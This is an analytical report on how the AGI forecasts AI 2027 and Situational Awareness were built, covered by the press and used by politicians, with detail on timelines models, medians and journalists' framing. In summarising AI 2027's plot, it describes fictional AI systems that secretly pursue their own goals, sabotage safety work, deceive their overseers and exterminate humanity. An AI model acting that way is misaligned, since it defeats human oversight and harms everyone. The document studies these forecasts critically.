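# How AI 2027 and Situational Awareness were received as forecasts backed by numbers

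## What the two forecasts say and what numbers stand behind them

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are the two best-known accounts of how artificial intelligence might overtake human ability within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Both forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2027 and superintelligence not long after. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any job a person can do from a computer, and superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

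Dates like these were not rare. *AI 2027* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). But a chief executive's remark comes without supporting calculations, while these two works included many. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner drew trend lines and added them up. The AI Futures Project published five research supplements and the code of two simulations with *AI 2027*. The rest of this report examines whether anybody believed the forecasts because of this material, so this section first explains what the numbers are and how much of the conclusion depends on them.

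### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he had a financial stake in its argument.

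*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a series of essays, each meant to stand on its own. It has five chapters, 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024). In the introduction, Aschenbrenner says he draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning the talk of San Francisco.

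*Situational Awareness* argues in its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". It says hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Most of the rest is about consequences: trillion-dollar computing clusters, laboratories too careless to keep their secrets from China, and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The later chapters have their own figures, but their urgency comes from the date argued for in the first.

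In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner traces AI progress to three sources and measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold changes. The first is compute, the computing power used to train a model, which had grown by about half an OOM a year, or a little over threefold. The second is better algorithms. He counts a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing as a tenfold gain in "effective compute", and he puts this trend at about half an OOM a year too. The third is what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by letting it reason step by step or use a web browser. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5% on a set of tasks and the same model with better follow-up training and tools scored nearly 40%.

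Situational Awareness forecasts a further gain of roughly 100,000-fold from compute and algorithms combined in the four years after GPT-4. It rates GPT-2 in 2019 as about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 as about as able as a smart high-schooler, so another jump of that size should lead to something like an expert who can do an AI researcher's job. Situational Awareness argues that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

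That graph, though, plots effective compute rather than the ability to do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner links the two by comparing models to students at successive levels of school, a comparison he himself calls "highly imperfect". He also leaves unhobbling off the graph and says it is the hardest of the three to quantify, although it is the one that is supposed to turn a chatbot into a worker. Near the end he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027," and in the next paragraph he warns that "the error bars are large" and that progress could stall if training data runs out. He gives ranges for the inputs but no probability for the outcome, so a reader can take away either the prediction or the warning.

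### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a story told period by period, starting in mid-2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also left OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had published a forecast of the next five years in which he foresaw US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled the computing and security forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the development of AGI, and on comments from more than a hundred people. They wanted the result to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", even though it would then depict only one of many possible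 futures.

Lifland summarised the plot in an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Through 2025 and 2026 AI agents get better at coding, and by early 2026 they make progress in AI software 50% faster. A fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field. In early 2027, with coding close to full automation, China steals the company's best model, and the race tightens. AI systems then do more and more of the research that improves them, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Meanwhile, staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own and may be sabotaging safety work. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

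AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on, the AIs pass their own goals to their successors and build up a robot economy, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works, though nobody in the story had time to be sure it would. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

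AI 2027 shows forecasts in a panel beside the story as the reader goes along, and the text itself gives figures such as the number of operations needed to train each model (2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^27 for OpenBrain's fictional Agent-1). Supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security support these numbers. Anyone can run the code behind the timelines and takeoff supplements, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 to whoever finds an error.

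Some of the supplements are more speculative than others. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) works from chip factories, packaging capacity and company spending plans to project that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. He calls this section and the one on who will own the chips relatively well informed and independent of the story. His later sections depend on AI progressing as fast as it does in the story, including his estimate that a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed. The AI goals supplement is more speculative still. Lifland recalled that the authors gave the particular goals they chose for the story's AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, since any specific guess would probably be wrong.

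The takeoff supplement covers the time from the "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human coders and is much faster and cheaper, to superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first estimate how long human researchers alone would need for each step, and then how much AI would speed up the work. For the last step, from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research to an AI vastly better at everything, their median is 95 years of human work, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. They estimate that AI makes the work 250 times faster at the start of that step. At that rate, 95 years of work would take about four and a half months, and the speed-up keeps growing during the step. Starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027, their simulation gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.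 The AI 2027 scenario places superintelligence in December 2027, well inside that range and four months before the median.

### How the timelines model works

The March 2027 date is itself a prediction, covered in the timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Under its strict definition of a superhuman coder, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no war or other catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption.

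Their simpler method extends a trend that METR had just published. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

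Then comes the shape of the curve. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before, and in this model 10% less. That sounds like a detail. But take Jurkovic's median guess that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, which is ten doublings up from 15 minutes. Ten doublings of 4.5 months take 45 months and end, counting from March 2025, in December 2028. If each one is 10% shorter than the last, they take 29 months and end in August 2027. Lifland thought the coder would need a horizon of about ten years, and there the same switch moves the date from 2031 to 2028. (The full model adds some months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts some because AI will speed up its own development.)

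The data available in April 2025 could not settle whether growth was exponential or superexponential. The argument for superexponential growth was mainly conceptual. Somebody who can manage a one-month project has most of the skills for a two-month project, whereas the step from one day to two is harder, and the same may hold for AI. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. He told AXRP that he leaned towards the superexponential view but weighted the two about equally because he was unsure how much empirical support it had and knew that others disagreed.

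A simulation turns guesses of this kind into a forecast by sampling. The authors supply a range for each unknown. The program draws one value from every range, calculates when the superhuman coder would arrive if those values were true, and repeats this many times. If a fifth of the runs end in 2027, the model's probability for 2027 is 20%. An 80% range leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the runs. The simulation works out exactly what follows from the inputs, but it can't make the inputs more accurate. The 15 minutes is a measurement, but the required horizon is a guess, and Lifland's range for it runs from one month to 1,200 years.

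The more elaborate method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had scored both humans and machines. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI will reach about the level of the best humans on it, then add time for what the test leaves out, such as very large codebases or work without ready-made checks. They had decent data for two of these gaps and say they estimated the others "much less rigorously". Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch supplied figures independently. The table gives the median forecasts as of April 2025 for when the superhuman coder will arrive, with 80% ranges in brackets.

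| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| RE-Bench method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Everyone's overall judgment, shown in the bottom row, was later than the dates from the models they had just filled in. In an early 2026 post for the AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland explained that his own judgment was later because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was muddled, rested on a poor framework or left things out. A reader who took the 2027 in the top row at face value was therefore trusting the model more than Lifland, its author, did.

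### Modal year and median year

AI 2027 took its title from its forecast's modal year, the single most likely one. The median year is the one by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

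When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander reported this on launch day in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He put the other members' medians, including his own, in the later 2020s or early 2030s and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than the team's middle expectation but too likely to rule out. This was also in a footnote on the site. In November 2025 the team added a paragraph to the front page saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

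A third date that could be called the forecast is the one the model gives when every input is set to its median value. The AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ a good deal from the median of the full simulation. If someone compares an old mode with a new median, or either with this single run, part of the apparent change in the forecast comes from using a different statistic.

### Which came first

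AI 2027 took its date mostly from Kokotajlo's median forecast rather than from the simulation behind the scenario. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, when that median was 2027. He recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo's reasons at the time were informal. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training aimed at such tasks might fix that. He also knew of no benchmark that looked likely to last beyond 2026 or 2027. METR's time-horizon data did not exist yet.

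The authors drew on the supplements at different stages of writing the story. The compute forecast came early, and they used its figures almost directly in the text, where the figures were easy to adjust. They listed possible AI goals before choosing the ones for the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would by then have required a lot of rewriting, so the authors changed little. The takeoff work did influence the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise, Lifland said, these two forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

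The modelling moved Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts in opposite directions. Early versions of the timelines model gave shorter timelines than Lifland had expected, and in December 2024 they helped bring his median for AGI forward from 2035 to 2032. In February 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his median later, from 2027 to 2028, chiefly because the RE-Bench argument had convinced him, though he suspected that his intuitions had shifted first. The scenario kept its 2027 date because, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "it would be annoying to change".

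The models still have some value as support, because a calculation done after the fact can test a date if it could have come out against it. But Lifland and Jurkovic chose many of the inputs by judgment, and they knew which year the story used. The FutureSearch forecasters, who had no story of their own to fit, gave the latest forecast. The takeoff supplement cannot support the 2027 date at all, because it takes March 2027 from the story as its starting point. AI 2027's *Research* page introduces the five supplements as "the detailed research supporting these predictions", which is fair if "supporting" means giving reasons but would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the predictions came from the research.

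### What would show that trust followed the numbers

To find out whether people trusted the forecasts because of the numbers, we need to measure trust and the strength of the numbers separately. Signs of trust include a newspaper printing a forecast date as a finding, an official citing it as a reason to act, an investor putting money on it, or an expert vouching for the method. These are better evidence than view counts, which measure only attention. The strength of the numbers depends on whether the code works as described, whether the date stays about the same when the inputs change slightly, whether specialists accept the calculations, and eventually whether events happen on schedule.

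The best evidence of whether the numbers led people to believe the forecasts comes from cases where either the numbers or people's belief changed and the other did not. *AI 2027* offers an unusually clear case. The AI Futures Project replaced the forecast's timelines model at the end of December 2025, and according to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. If people had believed the forecast because of the old model, their confidence should have dropped when it was replaced. *Situational Awareness* allows a rougher comparison, since it won a large audience without a simulation, using only arithmetic that a reader can redo on paper.

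Readers had other reasons to trust the forecasts, which makes it hard to tell how much the numbers persuaded them. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had held up well, both lead authors had worked at OpenAI, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027* on its front page. A reader could reasonably give weight to any of these without opening a supplement. AI also kept improving, which could sustain belief in the general picture even when a particular model of it failed. The mere presence of numbers can also persuade. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander thought the supplements turned *AI 2027* from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", but he brought this up because a lot of people seemed not to have noticed them.

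## How the press presented the numbers

Alexander's impression that people had overlooked the supplements fits the news coverage. In five substantial pieces on *AI 2027* from major outlets, no journalist mentioned the supplements, the timelines model or the code. *Situational Awareness* had no simulation, but *Fortune* mentioned its trend lines without giving any figures from them.

Within a few weeks of AI 2027's launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to their site and listed appearances on shows as different as the New York Times' *Hard Fork* and that of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. Kevin Roose's report for the New York Times came out in launch week and reached readers abroad through reprints such as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In May, Ross Douthat, an opinion columnist at the same paper, interviewed Kokotajlo on his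 podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) and recommended the episode in a newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025). In August, the BBC World Service published *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute video that acts out the story in AI-generated scenes. Axios' *First look* (2026) revisited the forecast when its authors published a new essay in July 2026.

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) ran a long profile of Aschenbrenner, who wrote Situational Awareness. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), in the same magazine, covered his wedding and the near-collapse of his hedge fund in the same week.

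| Piece | Supplements, code or trend lines | Date given for the forecast | Who comments on the evidence | Grounds for belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, April 2025 | none | end of 2027 "or so" | Ali Farhadi, against; Roose adds his own doubts | OpenAI past, both authors' forecasting records, a year of work |
| Douthat, interview, May 2025 | none | 2027, which Kokotajlo changes to 2028 | only Kokotajlo and Douthat | OpenAI past, comparison with wartime industry |
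| Douthat, newsletter, May 2025 | none | the next two years | only Douthat | recent AI progress, the 2021 forecast, beliefs of industry leaders |
| BBC World Service, August 2025 | none | 2027 | Gary Marcus, against | authors' standing as AI researchers, welcome from other experts |
| Axios, July 2026 | none | none beyond the title | nobody | OpenAI past, Vance's reading, the stir it caused |
| Fortune, profile, October 2025 | trend lines, without figures | none | Sholto Douglas, for; others on its novelty | trend lines, insider status, the fund's returns |
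| Roytburg, July 2026 | none | none | nobody | the fund's growth |

Seven hand-picked pieces, two of them by one columnist and two from one magazine, are too few for percentages. They can show what some prominent journalists emphasised and left out, but not what readers believed, because readers could also consult the supplements on the AI 2027 site. None of the seven pieces mentions AI 2027's simulation, so anyone who came to believe the forecast from these pieces alone did so without knowing about it.

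News reports have little room for probability distributions, but lack of space only partly explains what the press left out. The transcript of Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo runs to 24 pages, and the two men spend more of it discussing whether AI could be conscious than why anyone should expect a superhuman coder in 2027.

Journalists also signaled how much evidence to expect through the labels they chose, since a reader would think to check the methods of a research paper but not those of a hypothetical. Roose called AI 2027 "rigorously researched science fiction", a label that credits it with research without describing that research. The BBC called it a research paper. The Lawfare podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) discussed the "hypothetical evolution of AI". The New York Times advertised "a series of predictions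 and warnings" in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a short description of Douthat's episode.

### What became of the dates

Roose visited the authors at their Berkeley office shortly before publication, and Kokotajlo listed four milestones on a whiteboard. He said that if current trends held, AI would be a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of that year. In late 2027 or early 2028 it would know more about building advanced AI than any person does, and superintelligence would follow soon after. He told Roose that the group predicted AIs better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Roose wrote that the authors expected such AIs in the next two to three years.

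Roose's article fairly reports what Kokotajlo told him, but not what the authors believed. It omits their median forecasts, which were later than the year it reports, in Lifland's case by several years. It would be unfair to blame this on careless reporting, because Kokotajlo presented the modal year as the group's prediction.

Six weeks later Douthat also opened his interview with 2027, and Kokotajlo corrected him early on. Kokotajlo said the scenario was a best guess with a lot of uncertainty, and that he would currently guess "more like 2028". Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilisation. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 since February, but neither man explained the difference between a modal year and a median, so a listener could easily have concluded that the forecast had slipped by a year in six weeks.

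Coverage distorted the date of human extinction even more. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. The narrator of the BBC video puts this in the mid-2030s, and the video's chapter list gives 2035. The video's description, also by BBC World Service, has AI going rogue in 2027 and causing extinction "within a decade". Three days later, Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, presented the video to readers of an Indian news site as a prediction that AI would destroy all of humanity by 2037, under a headline offering footage of exactly how it would happen. The date had moved seven years, and an event from one of two alternative endings had become a flat prediction. None of these versions required the compute forecast or the takeoff model, and nothing in either would have produced 2037.

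Some coverage did better. In January 2026, when newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But the problem persists. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently hosted Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Patel (2026) introduced the episode in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, where he gave 2040 as Erdil's median for full automation and wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", without saying what kind of estimate the second date was.

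### The grounds journalists gave

AI 2027 states on its front page that trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes informed the scenario. The list does not include the simulations, and the link to the supplements comes further down. Digital Journal copied the list's wording. Roose mainly used the experience at OpenAI and the forecasting successes, which make a better story than a trend extrapolation. The journalists' emphasis was therefore fairly close to that of AI 2027.

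Journalists cited Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI more often than any other credential. Roose reported that he had worked on the company's governance team, where he wrote detailed internal reports about how a race to AGI might unfold, and that he left because he thought OpenAI was acting recklessly. This makes him a good witness to what people inside the companies discuss, and Douthat questioned him as one. Kokotajlo answered that leaders had been talking for years about losing control of AI, and about who might use it to become dictator. That experience is relevant to the events AI 2027 describes, but much less relevant to estimating how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs, and the forecast date depends on that estimate.

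The other credential is *What 2026 Looks Like*, the forecast Kokotajlo published in August 2021. Roose told readers that a number of its predictions had proved prescient but didn't name any. The AI 2027 site lists four: the export controls, the $100 million training runs, chain-of-thought (a model writing out its reasoning step by step), and inference scaling (getting better answers by using more computing power when the model runs). The authors add that he got many things wrong.

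When Kokotajlo wrote his post, Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten, it took a great deal of effort to get a model to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. Yet he thought someone who read the post without checking its date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander also suggested that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later because people there had noticed the post. If so, the forecast and the OpenAI job are not independent credentials, since the forecast helped him get the job.

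Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is evidence of good judgment, probably the best in these articles, but it supports a narrower claim than the coverage implied. The post ended with 2026 and the promised sequel never appeared, so it can't show that he is good at predicting what happens once AI automates AI research, which is the part of AI 2027 that people find hard to believe. He also made the forecast without a simulation, so its success is a reason to trust his informal judgment but isn't evidence for or against the timelines model. Selection is also a problem, because people remember the bold forecasters of 2021 who turned out right. Douthat claimed in his newsletter that aggressive predictions about AI have tended to be better guides than cautious ones, which would ease this concern, but Kokotajlo's forecast was the only example he gave.

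That claim was the first of three reasons Douthat gave for taking the forecast seriously. The second was that slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems, such as human obsolescence and the risk of a disaster. The third was that many of the people running the AI industry share these visions, which he thought notable even for readers who consider them deluded. Only the first reason depends on whether AI 2027 is accurate, so a reader persuaded by the other two would have no cause to change their mind if its timelines model failed.

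Kokotajlo argued in much the same way in the one exchange where Douthat pressed him on a number, the time superintelligence would need to fill the world with robot factories. Douthat, thinking of zoning rules and supply chains, bet on five to ten years. Kokotajlo expected it to go much faster. He said the United States converted car factories to build bombers in a couple of years during the Second World War, and a superintelligence ought to be able to convert existing car factories to build robots in less than one, maybe in six months. Listeners could at least hear where the estimate came from, though it was a guess based on an analogy. Kokotajlo then said it didn't matter much politically whether the economic transformation took one year or five, because if the AIs had been deceiving everybody all along, people would have no obvious way to turn the situation around even in five years.

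By July 2026 AI 2027's fame was also serving as a credential. Axios introduced the authors' new essay, which proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, by recalling that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027 and that it had drawn a lot of attention from AI researchers and the media. Axios didn't mention that the AI Futures Project had replaced the original timelines model half a year earlier. The authors use press coverage in a similar way. The AI 2027 site puts "TIME100, NYT piece" in brackets after Kokotajlo's name, before any description of his work.

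### The sceptics

Roose treated AI 2027's critics with some respect and quoted one of them, Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle laboratory. Farhadi had reviewed AI 2027 and told Roose that it didn't "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". This is the most direct challenge to the evidence in any of the seven pieces, but Roose doesn't report which evidence Farhadi found inadequate, whether he had looked at the supplements or what would have satisfied him.

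Roose did not print a direct reply either. The closest thing to one in his article concerns the AI agents of early 2025, which he said could barely order a burrito without getting stuck. The authors were confident that such weaknesses would shrink quickly once AI could code well enough to speed up AI research.

The AI 2027 site has a better answer to Farhadi's criticism, and it partly concedes the point. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it largely extends straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and they call this inherently much less predictable. The pace they depict for 2027 is roughly their median guess, but they think progress could plausibly be five times slower or faster. They and Farhadi might therefore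 have agreed about much of the scenario's second half. The Times didn't report these caveats or give readers a way to check either his criticism or the forecasters' confidence.

Roose's own doubts were more specific than Farhadi's. He wasn't convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he was wary of forecasts in which progress is smooth and exponential, with no major bottlenecks. AI 2027's takeoff supplement doesn't treat those skills as automatic, since it gives separate estimates for the steps after the superhuman coder. But AI 2027 gives superexponential growth as much weight as exponential growth, which is a bolder assumption than the one Roose described and gave readers more reason to be wary.

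The BBC's critic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of the industry's claims. He called the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon", and he liked how vividly it made people think about regulation and treaties. In setting out the critics' case, the narrator of the BBC World Service video says that AI 2027 "fails to detail" how the AI agents make such huge leaps in intelligence. This is wrong, because the takeoff supplement tries to explain those leaps one milestone at a time. The real dispute is over how good the explanation is. A critic could fairly call it unconvincing, and for the last step the authors' own range is so wide that they come close to admitting they don't know.

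The BBC also offered driverless cars as a warning, saying that people predicted large numbers of them ten years ago and that they have only just begun to make a small impact in some cities. Like the argument from Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, this one relies on the record of similar predictions, but it supports the opposite conclusion. Both have the same weakness, which is that whoever makes the argument can choose the example. Thomas Larsen then spoke for the authors about AI 2027's slowdown ending and the danger of a tiny group holding so much power. He does not address in the video whether the leaps are plausible.

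### Fortune's profile of Aschenbrenner

*Fortune*'s profile of Aschenbrenner described the numerical argument and called it the core of Situational Awareness. The profile runs to several thousand words but never mentions that Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. Roose's report, by contrast, gave a date but no model.

The magazine also asked why so many people were willing to trust a newcomer. It interviewed more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors and Silicon Valley insiders. They repeatedly mentioned his skill at turning ideas already circulating in the AI laboratories into a convincing narrative. A longtime specialist in AI governance said that he had taken the common wisdom of those laboratories and packaged it very nicely. "Even if the details were wrong, the timing was perfect," said a former OpenAI researcher, speaking about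 how Aschenbrenner had won the attention of powerful people.

*Fortune* treated "the math itself" as the core of *Situational Awareness*, meaning scaling curves suggesting that AI's capabilities rise exponentially with the data and computing power applied to the same basic algorithms. Aschenbrenner's argument is slightly different, because he relies on a comparison with schoolchildren to get from effective compute to ability. *Fortune*'s version leaves out this comparison, the weakest step in the argument, so the curves seem to show ability directly.

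The profile also gives none of the figures from the essay's argument. It does report other numbers, including $1.5 billion under management, a 47% return after fees in the first half of 2025, and $459 million in Intel call options, which are bets that the share price will rise. A week later Fortune (2025) praised the essay's writing for its "clarity and theoretical forcefulness."

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic and Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate, comes closest in the profile to vouching for the trend lines. He said that if the trend continued "we end up in some pretty wild places", and he admired Aschenbrenner's willingness to bet on it. That leaves open whether the trend will continue, and nobody else in the profile discusses the question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called the essay one of the most extraordinary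 documents he had ever read. He remembered thinking that some general would read it and conclude that it required action. The critics in the profile mostly attacked Aschenbrenner's motives, his youth and his inexperience with money. The profile would have benefited from a sceptic like Farhadi, who doubted the forecast itself.

Press coverage treated the fund's returns as a test of the forecast, because there was no other. Graham Duncan, an investor in the fund and an adviser to it, told *Fortune* that Aschenbrenner's credibility was cemented in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, AI shares fell and the fund bought. Duncan added that Aschenbrenner could yet be proven wrong. By the following summer, according to Roytburg, the fund had grown to $45 billion and its founder was known as the "Nostradamus of AI". In July 2026 the fund lost 67%, though it was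 still up 80% on the year. The gains behind the nickname and the July loss both came from heavily leveraged bets on companies such as memory-chip makers. Their shares could soar because AI companies were spending heavily, and they fell that month because traders doubted that the spending would pay off, so neither movement measured how close AGI was.

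## What politicians, officials and investors did with the forecasts

JD Vance, the US vice president, is the most senior politician known to have read *AI 2027*. Douthat (2025) interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, which came out on 21 May, six days after Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo. Vance said he worried about AI and had read Kokotajlo's paper, though he hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't mention 2027, a probability or a milestone.

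Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI. He was responding to the story in AI 2027 and to the policy question it raises, which is roughly the one the story's committee has to vote on.

Vance does not seem to have adopted the forecast itself. Earlier in the interview he played down the risk to jobs, citing bank tellers, who kept their jobs after cash machines arrived and did slightly different work. That view is reasonable for most past technology, but it is hard to reconcile with a forecast in which AI does every kind of office work within three years, and he didn't try to do so.

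### Two readings of Vance's answer

People who wanted officials to consider a pause disagreed about whether this was good news. The hopeful ones saw it as a remarkable result for a single piece of writing. In their view, officials in Washington had spent a decade approaching new technologies by asking how to beat China, and now a vice president treated a pause as conceivable because AI might escape human control. He also engaged with the idea when he could have dismissed it, asking whether China would stop too, which is a question anyone who proposes a pause has to answer.

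On the pessimistic reading, *AI 2027* failed with the sort of person it needed to persuade. Vance saw a pause mainly as a way of losing to China, and a politician who has to choose between a pause and beating China will always choose to beat China. Presenting the decision as that choice is therefore one of the most effective ways to make officials resist every argument for slowing down.

Vance's interview with Douthat shows that he was willing to discuss a pause, but it can't show that *AI 2027* made him willing. Three months earlier, he had warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry and promised to cut red tape, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. His "I don't know" in the interview was much less firm, but the difference may reflect the setting. The speech was prepared for foreign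 governments, while the interview was a relaxed conversation with a sympathetic columnist, and Douthat was the one who brought up a pause.

Other statements by Vance and the administration fit the gloomy reading better. Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that the United States was probably 12 months ahead of China, maybe two years, in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, according to The Blaze. He called that "not very far ahead at all" and feared that America might never regain its edge if China caught up. He was therefore considering a number, the length of the lead, which matters a good deal to whether the United States could pause. A country that is a year ahead could in principle stop for some months and still be in front, but Vance took the lead to be too short for that.

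In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". An analysis in Lawfare puts the idea of a race with China at the centre of the administration's turn to deregulation, and cites Vance's worry about pausing as part of it. The plan's stated reason for racing is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set world standards and gain the economic and military benefits. That reason would hold even if superintelligence never came. Racing China became policy, but apparently for reasons that had little to do with either forecast, and the idea was already prevailing before Vance read one of them.

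### The date Congress heard

On 25 June, a month after the Vance interview, members of Congress discussed superintelligence at some length at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The witnesses, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works on AI policy, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought it the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". If members had known the numbers in *AI 2027* by then, the hearing would have been a natural place to cite them.

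Nobody at the hearing named *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, their authors or their models, but Clark gave the committee a date very close to theirs. He said that powerful AI, which he defined as something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027.

At the hearing, Clark used his date to argue that Congress should keep open the option of state laws on AI if it couldn't agree on a federal one, and that the government should have standard tests for national security risks within a year. He also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for advanced AI by 2027. He gave no calculation for the date, and no member asked how he had arrived at it. He was inconsistent about how firm it was. In his opening statement he said the technology "could be buildable" by then, but in reply to a question about state laws he said Anthropic expected it to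 arrive at the end of 2026. Later he spoke of powerful systems in "several years" and said Congress should be ready in three or four years for a conversation about their effects on society. Anthropic had a large stake in the subject, and Congress treated its timeline much as the newspapers had treated Kokotajlo's.

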